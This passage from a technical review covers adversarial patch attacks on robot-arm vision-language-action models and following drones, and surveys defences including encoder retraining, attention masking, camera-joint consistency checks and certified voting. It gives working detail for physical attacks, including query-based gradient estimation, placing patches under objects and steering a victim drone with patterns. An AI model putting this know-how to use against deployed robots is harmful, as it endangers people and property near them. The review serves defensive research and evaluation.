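4. It repeats the second and third steps, 200 times in the main experiments, and turns the final list back into a picture.

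Each round calculates

z_next = D(0.8z + 0.2z_plain) − s · g,

where D removes the noise, z_plain is the unattacked version, s is the step size and g is the gradient of the loss. Blending in 20% of the unattacked version helps keep the patch natural-looking.

An attacker who knows the network can calculate g directly, using cross-entropy as the loss. With queries alone, the attacker estimates it from K random changes:

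g = (c / K) · Σ (L_k − b) · ε_k.

ε_k is a random change, L_k is the loss after making it, b is a reference value and c is a scaling factor. If a change gives a lower loss than b, subtracting g moves the picture in that change's direction. The loss here is the squared difference between the actual and target movements. A small change in the patch can produce a small change in the movement, so the returned actions provide useful guidance. For Vector, which had only three possible actions, the attacker needed the Q-values as well.

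The default search uses 2,048 queries for each of 100 updates, or 204,800 per patch. At ten queries a second, this would take nearly six hours. In one test, reducing the search to 128 queries per update lowered the robot's failure rate from 100% to 49%.

The table gives average failure rates in LIBERO for patches from the main simulated setting.

| Patch | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 14.5% |
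| Ordinary picture | 39.5% | 20.8% |
| Attack with full knowledge | 100% | 100% |
| Attack with queries | 86% | 100% |

Han and colleagues conclude that the failures came from optimising the patch, not from the presence of a picture. This is only partly right for OpenVLA, because an ordinary picture raised its failure rate by 16 percentage points. On the Long tasks, the robot failed in 46.3% of runs without a patch, 67% with an ordinary picture and 80% with the query-based attack. The success against π0-FAST doesn't show that the attack transfers to an unfamiliar model, because this kind of black-box attack relies on querying the model it targets.

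Han and colleagues also checked whether the robot performed the attacker's target action. OpenVLA's actions matched the target in 25% of steps without a patch, 67.3% with the query-based patch and 82% with the white-box patch. The match rate is better evidence of control than the failure rate, since a robot can fail in many ways the attacker didn't choose.

In a physical test, Han and colleagues held a printed patch in view of the camera above a Franka arm that was putting bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the patch appeared, resumed when they removed it and stopped again when they put it back. The same set-up also produced mistaken forward movements. The repeated stopping makes a coincidence unlikely, but they don't say how many trials they ran. They also don't report trying an ordinary printed picture, so any unfamiliar sheet might have stopped the arm.

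### Choosing which object the robot fails to handle

Liu and colleagues put the same kind of patch under an object to make the robot fail at handling it. Besides vision-language-action models, they attacked world action models, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. With full access to one world action model, FastWAM, they computed a patch on the ten Long tasks. They then used it unchanged on two other world action models, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy, and on the vision-language-action models OpenVLA-OFT and π0.

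The loss compares the network's internal values just before it produces an action. Let h be these values without the patch and h_p the values with it. Liu and colleagues computed one patch to maximise the relative distance between them and another to maximise the difference in direction:

D_R = ‖h_p − h‖ / ‖h‖

D_C = 1 − cos(h_p, h).

If the patch doubles every value in h, D_R is 1 but D_C is 0, because the direction hasn't changed. If it turns h by 60° without changing its length, D_R is again 1 but D_C is 0.5. Neither loss specifies a particular wrong movement, so an attacker can use one patch on tasks that require different actions.

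The table gives success rates in LIBERO, averaged over 400 runs. The random pattern had the same size and positions as the computed ones.

| Policy | No patch | Random pattern | Relative-distance patch | Direction patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (known to the attacker) | 95.5% | 62.25% | 35.25% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92.25% | 41.75% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86% | 41.25% | 38.75% |
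| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 49.25% | 50% |
| π0 | 93% | 76.25% | 24.25% | 26% |

These are the strongest results for transfer to unfamiliar models, because the patches lowered success rates much more than random patterns did on all four models. The difference varied between task sets. Cosmos Policy completed every Object task with a random pattern but only 7% to 8% with the computed patches. On the Spatial tasks, however, FastWAM succeeded about as often with the relative-distance patch (58%) as with a random pattern (55%).

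The attack was much weaker when the patch was not under the object. When Liu and colleagues moved the relative-distance patch from there to other parts of the table, π0's success rate rose from 24.25% to between 50% and 77%. FastWAM succeeded in at least 76% of runs with the computed patch elsewhere on the table, compared with 62.25% with a random pattern under the object. An attacker might therefore gain more from placing the patch well than from computing its pattern.

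The patch's position may also help explain why results for the same method differ between studies. Lu and colleagues computed their universal patch with OpenVLA as the surrogate and kept it clear of the objects, and π0 succeeded in 86% of runs. Liu and colleagues recomputed the patch with FastWAM as the surrogate and put it under the objects, and π0 succeeded in 49%. Because the surrogates also differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position.

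Liu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could choose which object was affected, using six tasks in which the robot had to move two objects. They put the patch, without recomputing it, under the second object. Across the five policies, the robot completed 10 of 300 runs with the relative-distance patch and 7 of 300 with the direction patch. It still handled the first object correctly in 87% of the failed runs with the relative-distance patch and 90% of those with the direction patch.

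The patch therefore disrupted the robot's work on the second object while leaving its work on the first mostly unaffected. This doesn't show that an attacker could disrupt only the first, because a robot that gets stuck on the first object may never reach the second.

Liu and colleagues also printed both patches and report that they disrupted a real robot's tasks. The set-up and detailed results are in a supplement, and the paper itself gives no success rate for the real robot. The numerical evidence that the patches transfer between models is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they still work when printed.

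### A pattern carried by another drone

*Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues, 2023) proposed mounting a patch on a drone, so that the attacker can move it around in the victim's view, whereas a patch on a table stays in place. The intended victim is a Crazyflie, a very small quadcopter that follows a person. Its neural network, PULP-Frontnet, estimates the person's position and heading from a greyscale camera image, and a separate controller uses the estimate to decide where to fly. The network learned from labelled images, not by reinforcement learning.

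The attacker knows the network and wants it to report a false position for the person. The controller then flies the drone to keep this imaginary person in view. For each of several false positions p_k, the attacker needs to know where the pattern P should appear in the image and how large it should be. A transformation T_k describes both, and the attacker minimises

L = average over images of Σ_k ‖ p_k − f(image with P placed by T_k) ‖,

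where f is the network's estimate. The pattern always appears upright, because a standard quadcopter can't tilt freely while it hovers.

Hanfeld and colleagues compared three ways of finding the pattern and its placements:

- **Joint optimisation** adjusts both together by following the gradient.
- **Split optimisation** alternates between them and tries random new placements, which helps it escape poor solutions.
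- **Hybrid optimisation** adjusts both together first, then refines only the placements with the help of random restarts.

The tests compared joint, split and hybrid optimisation on recorded images, using two false positions, each a metre ahead of the drone and a metre to one side. Over ten repetitions, the hybrid method's average error was 42% lower than the joint method's and 4% lower than the split method's. Split and hybrid optimisation took roughly 30 times as long as joint optimisation.

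A single pattern may not produce every false position equally well. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, 2023) therefore extends the method to several patterns. For each false position, the program weights each pattern's error L_m by e^(−L_m), so that more accurate patterns count for more. If two patterns have errors of 0.2 m and 1.5 m, their weights are 79% and 21%. The optimisation can then tailor each pattern to the false positions it produces best. An attacking drone could carry up to four patterns on the sides of a box and turn to show the right one.

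To steer the victim, the attacker's program:

1. calculates where each combination of pattern and placement would make the victim fly
2. picks the one that would bring the victim closest to the desired place
3. works out where the attacking drone must be to show the pattern at that position and size
4. flies there, and repeats the process as both drones move.

Besides a copy of the network, the attacker therefore needs to know the victim's position and orientation throughout the flight. The method lets the attacker respond to what the victim does, which isn't possible with a fixed poster. Hanfeld and colleagues demonstrated it in physical flights with two drones. The attacker used printed patterns to lead away a drone that was supposed to follow a person.

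## Defences against printed patches

Developers can defend a policy against printed patches by retraining it, cleaning up its camera images or checking those images against other sensors. An attacker with a copy of the defended policy can then compute a new patch that takes the defence into account. Success against old patches is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, and the important test is against recomputed patches. The recent defences described here protect vision-language-action models that control robot arms. It is unclear how well they would work on a car, which has less time to react.

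### Retraining the vision encoder

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, retrained only OpenVLA's vision encoder. Let E be the encoder in training and E₀ a frozen copy of the original. Training minimises

0.5 · ‖E(clean) − E₀(clean)‖² + 0.5 · ‖E(patched) − E₀(clean)‖²,

where "clean" and "patched" are the same image without and with a patch. The first part preserves the features of clean images, so that the rest of the model can still use them. The second teaches the encoder to produce the same features when a patch is present. The program keeps improving the patch during training and restarts it from random noise every 1,000 rounds, which stops the encoder from learning to ignore only one pattern.

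The training patches came from Xu and colleagues' own attack, which disturbs the encoder's features. On the LIBERO tasks, retraining reduced the average failure rate under this attack from 100% to 66%. Under the furthest-action patch, which targets the final movement, the rate fell only from 97% to 78%. Without a patch, the failure rate rose by about 1.5 percentage points. Xu and colleagues don't describe recomputing any patch against the finished encoder in their main experiments.

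### Structure-aware fine-tuning

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, argue that matching features across the whole image isn't enough, because a movement often depends on a few small areas, such as the gripper and the object. To demonstrate this, they built an attack on the attention that determines the movement. Certain positions in the model, called action tokens, produce this movement. The attack looks for the patch that maximises

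0.8 · A + 0.2 · D + 0.5 · T.

Here A is the average attention that the action tokens give to the patch, D measures how poorly the patched image's features match those of the clean image, and T is the change in how well the image matches the instruction. The program also randomly rotates, moves and rescales the patch, with slight changes in perspective and lighting. OpenVLA failed every task under this attack. With a random pattern instead, it failed 36% to 76% of tasks, depending on the task set.

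The defence trains a "student" encoder on disturbed images while a "teacher", trained on clean data, processes the clean versions. It minimises

L = 0.5 · L_features + 1.0 · L_attention + 0.3 · L_geometry.

- **L_features** is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the student's features and the teacher's.
- **L_attention** is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the attention of the action tokens in the two models.
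- **L_geometry** compares the similarity between each pair of image regions in the two models, and gives more weight to regions that matter for the instruction.

For example, the teacher's action tokens might give 60% of their attention to a cup, 30% to the gripper and 10% to the area where the patch will go. If a patch changes the student's shares to 10%, 10% and 80%, the divergence is 0.28. Training that moves the student's shares to 50%, 30% and 20% reduces the divergence to 0.01. In the geometry part, the weight of a pair of regions is the square of the product of their importance values. A pair with values of 0.8 and 0.9 therefore counts 64 times as much as a pair with values of 0.1 and 0.9.

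Only the encoder's parameters change, so the robot runs as fast as before. The table gives average failure rates over the four LIBERO task sets.

| Patch | No defence | Retraining by Xu and colleagues | Structure-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 26.8% | 23.5% |
| Random pattern | 49.5% | 27.2% | 24.6% |
| Furthest action | 97.3% | 78.3% | 26.8% |
| Wrong direction | 97.4% | 61.4% | 26.0% |
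| Feature attack of Xu and colleagues | 100% | 65.8% | 27.4% |
| Attention attack | 100% | 96.6% | 28.6% |

Zhang and colleagues obtained the 28.6% in the last row by recomputing the patch against the fine-tuned model. This is only about five points worse than the result with no patch, which is strong evidence that the defence works against this particular attack. But the new patch was still designed to capture attention, which is what the fine-tuning protects. An attacker who knew of the defence might target the final movement instead, and Zhang and colleagues don't report recomputing the furthest-action patch against the fine-tuned model.

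The comparison with the earlier defence is also less direct than it appears. All 20 of its failure rates in the first five rows, before averaging over task sets, match those published by Xu and colleagues to one decimal place, although most of the reported spreads differ. Independent runs would hardly ever agree so closely, so the figures probably come from the earlier paper. If so, the two defences may not have been tested against the same patches.

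On the Spatial tasks, removing the attention part of the objective raised failures under the attention attack from 17.0% to 87.5%. Removing the feature part raised failures on clean images from 14.4% to 31.6%.

Zhang and colleagues then tested a printed patch on a real PiPER arm, with 100 trials per condition for each task. They varied the objects' starting positions and the camera's viewpoint and distance. The table gives success rates.

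| Task | No patch, no defence | Patch, no defence | Patch, earlier retraining | Patch, structure-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 79% | 32% | 51% | 74% |
| Open a drawer | 71% | 23% | 42% | 63% |
| Stack objects | 66% | 14% | 29% | 58% |

The margin of error is about 10 points, so chance can't explain gains of 40 points or more over the undefended robot. But every model was tested against the same printed patch, so the physical test doesn't cover an attacker who adapts to the defence. The paper also gives no physical success rates for an ordinary printed sheet or for the fine-tuned model without a patch.

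### Finding and masking the patch

Some defences leave the model unchanged and edit its input while the robot works. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, use the model's own attention to find the patch:

1. The program looks for areas that attract attention over many images. It discounts the arm and gripper, whose positions it calculates from the joint readings.
2. It tries nine edits on each suspicious area, such as blurring it, painting it grey or filling it in from its surroundings.
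3. It chooses the edit that best draws attention away from the area and makes the model more certain of its next movement. A different kind of edit must leave the attention elsewhere in the image similar.
4. It keeps the edit for 20 control steps, with brief checks in between, and then compares it with new candidates.

The defence raised OpenVLA's success rate in LIBERO under the furthest-action patch from 0% to 52.9%, compared with 68.75% for the undefended model without a patch. PAD, an existing method that uses a separate image-segmentation model to locate patches, reached 40.8%. The new defence raised the success rate of another model, NORA, only from 37.1% to 40.1%.

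Masking can also remove parts of the image that the robot needs. When the researchers put a harmless grey square in the image, the defence lowered OpenVLA's success rate from 67.9% to 59.2%. Most of the loss was on the Long tasks, where the rate fell from 53.3% to 28.3%.

The average time per control step doubled, from 0.27 to 0.55 seconds. The added time comes from a pause of almost six seconds at each full check, while the steps between checks take no longer than usual. A simulator can wait during the pause, but a real robot would have to stop or keep following old instructions. The tests used patches that were computed beforehand and never adapted to the defence. An attacker who knew that the program discounts attention near the arm might try putting the patch there.

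In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) look for the patch inside the model instead of in the image. They found an internal feature that becomes active when a patch appears, and trained a simple detector to decide when to suppress it. In tests where the patch appeared ten times per run, the detector caught it in 85% of cases and raised false alarms in under 1%. But the success rate of the model π0.5 rose only from 26.0% to 32.4%. Suppressing the feature with perfect knowledge of when the patch was present gave 29.2%, so missed detections weren't the main problem. Suppressing one feature apparently leaves most of the patch's effect in place. All the tests were in simulation, and they leave unfamiliar attacks to future work.

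### Comparing the camera with other sensors

A patch can change how a robot's arm appears in the model's features, but it can't change the sensors that measure the arm's joints. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, use this difference to detect attacks. From the joint readings, the arm's known shape and the camera's position, their program calculates which cells of the image should contain the robot. It also measures how robot-like the vision encoder's features are in each cell, then calculates

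D = √( Σ p_k · d_k² ),

where p_k is cell k's share of the total robot-likeness and d_k is its distance from the nearest cell that should contain the robot. If 10% of the robot-likeness lies eight cells away and the rest is in the right place, D is 2.5 cells. If a patch raises the misplaced share to 60%, D rises to 6.2. Once D passes a threshold, the program masks the areas that contribute most until D falls below the threshold or it reaches a limit on masking.

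The check works only if the attack disturbs the robot's appearance in the features. Some published patches do this by creating a "phantom robot", and others by suppressing the features of the real one. An attacker who knew of the check could try to leave the robot's features unchanged. Wang and colleagues tested two such attacks in simulation, one that preserved the robot's features and one that kept D small. They report that both patches were less effective as a result. They also report that the defence helped on a real WidowX arm, where it needed a calibrated camera and trustworthy joint readings.

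A second camera may help, but it isn't a reliable defence. Xu and colleagues' patches made OpenVLA, which uses one camera, fail every task, while two models that also use a wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, failed 65% and 46% of tasks. But the models differ in other ways too, and Zhang and colleagues' attention attack later made OpenVLA-OFT fail at least 93.6% of tasks in every set. A model that receives two views doesn't necessarily compare them. A separate check could test whether the views disagree about where an object is, although an attacker might then design one patch that gives the same false position in both.

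Comparing successive images helps detect a patch that misleads the policy only briefly, but not one that misleads it in the same way in every image. For example, patches have caused vision-language models to give long runs of unsafe driving recommendations.

### When masking comes too late

Masking a patch doesn't undo the movements the robot has already made. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured how soon a defence has to act. They let a digital patch mislead a simulated arm, then removed the patch and let the original policy continue with clean images. They timed each attack from when the patch began to noticeably change the robot's movements.

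On the Long tasks, the policy completed 70.7% of runs when the patch disappeared after 0.4 seconds and 36.2% when it disappeared after two seconds. It completed 95.7% when a random pattern was shown for two seconds. The size of the errors didn't explain the difference, because the policy still completed 89.9% of runs when the researchers instead added errors of the same size in random directions. The computed patch therefore left the arm in positions that were unusually hard to recover from in the remaining time.

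Wu and colleagues also retrained the policy on situations that attacks had created, and switched to the retrained version while the patch was still visible. The policy completed 47.4% of selected Long runs when the switch came after 0.4 seconds and 20.5% when it came after two seconds, compared with 7.7% without a defence. Simpler training on patched images did about as well. The test patches were new to the policy, but the researchers don't report testing patches computed against the retrained version.

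### A guarantee from a vote

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a given size can change the result, whatever its pattern. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) describes such a defence for image classifiers. The defence shows the classifier only a small part of the image at a time and relies on the patch occupying one connected area.

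In a simplified version, the delivery robot's camera image is 12 columns wide, and the policy chooses between "left", "right" and "straight on". The program follows three steps:

1. It makes 12 copies of the image, each showing two neighbouring columns and hiding the rest. (The last copy shows the first and last columns.)
2. The network chooses an action for each copy.
3. The robot carries out the action with the most votes.

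A poster three columns wide can appear in at most four copies. The other eight contain no trace of it, so their votes stay the same. Suppose the vote without the poster is 11 for "straight on" and one for "left". At worst, the poster switches four votes, and "straight on" still wins by seven to five. If the original vote is nine to three, the poster could reverse it to five to seven, so there is no guarantee. In general, with copies s columns wide and a patch up to m columns wide, the winner's lead must exceed

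2 · (m + s − 1).

Here that is eight votes. Knowing about the defence doesn't help the attacker, because the calculation already assumes that every vote the poster can reach favours the attacker. The drawback is that the network must choose well from narrow strips.

*PatchGuard* (2020) applies a similar idea inside the network. Each feature depends on only a small area of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few features. The corrupted features need very large values to change the result, so the defence masks such values.

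### From one label to a sequence of movements

For a policy with a small set of discrete actions, voting could in principle protect a whole run. If the robot starts in the same place and the poster doesn't change the result of any vote, the robot takes the same actions and follows the same route as it would without the poster.

This argument fails when the output is a continuous steering angle, because twelve copies may give 12 slightly different angles, with no majority. The developer could guarantee that the angle stays within, say, 2° of the normal one, but small errors can add up. If the robot moves 10 cm per command and each command turns it 2° too far left, after 20 commands it faces 40° off course and has drifted 70 cm sideways. The policy might steer back, but a guarantee for each image doesn't ensure that it will. The drift also takes the robot to places it would not otherwise have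 visited, where the check may fail.

Some guarantees rely on adding random noise to the input. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that an agent's actions can reveal information about this noise, which the attacker can use to choose the next change to the input. The standard calculation of such a guarantee for a single image doesn't account for this. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead certifies the total reward over a run, against attackers who adapt between steps.

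Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, designed a certificate for continuous movements. The program covers one area of the image with a mask and asks the model for a movement, Aᵢ. It keeps this mask, adds a second one in each possible position j, and obtains the movements Aᵢⱼ. The robot carries out Aᵢ with a certificate if, for every j,

difference(Aᵢⱼ, Aᵢ) ≤ τ · Qᵢⱼ.

Qᵢⱼ reflects how much that pair of masks normally changes the movement, and τ is a tolerance set from clean runs. If the check fails, the program tries another first mask. The masks overlap so that at least one completely covers any patch up to the permitted size. For example, with masks 75 pixels wide placed in steps of 38 pixels, this holds for any patch up to 38 pixels wide. One of the second masks therefore hides the whole patch, so Aᵢ can pass the check only if it is close to a movement that the patch could not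 influence.

A run receives a certificate only if every decision passes. The certificate proves that the movements stayed within the tolerance, but it shows that the robot completed its task only if every run within the tolerance succeeds. Lu and colleagues set the tolerance so that a clean run has at least a 50% chance of passing. Raising that chance would weaken the guarantee. A patch can also appear larger than the permitted size as the wrist camera approaches it.

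With 64 mask positions, one of the settings tested, a certified decision needs at least 65 runs of the model. In simulation, OpenVLA-OFT completed 94% of tasks under patch attacks, all with certificates. π0 completed 83.5% of tasks and completed 61.75% with certificates. An attacker can't invalidate a certificate by recomputing the patch, but could design a patch that makes the checks fail, in which case the robot carries out an uncertified movement. The tests used patches from published attack methods that aren't designed to do this.

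Lu and colleagues also tried the defence on a real robot arm controlled by π0.5, with ten trials per condition. The arm succeeded nine times without a patch, four times with a patch, and six times with both a patch and the defence. Three of those six successes had certificates. With so few trials, the improvement from four to six could easily be due to chance.
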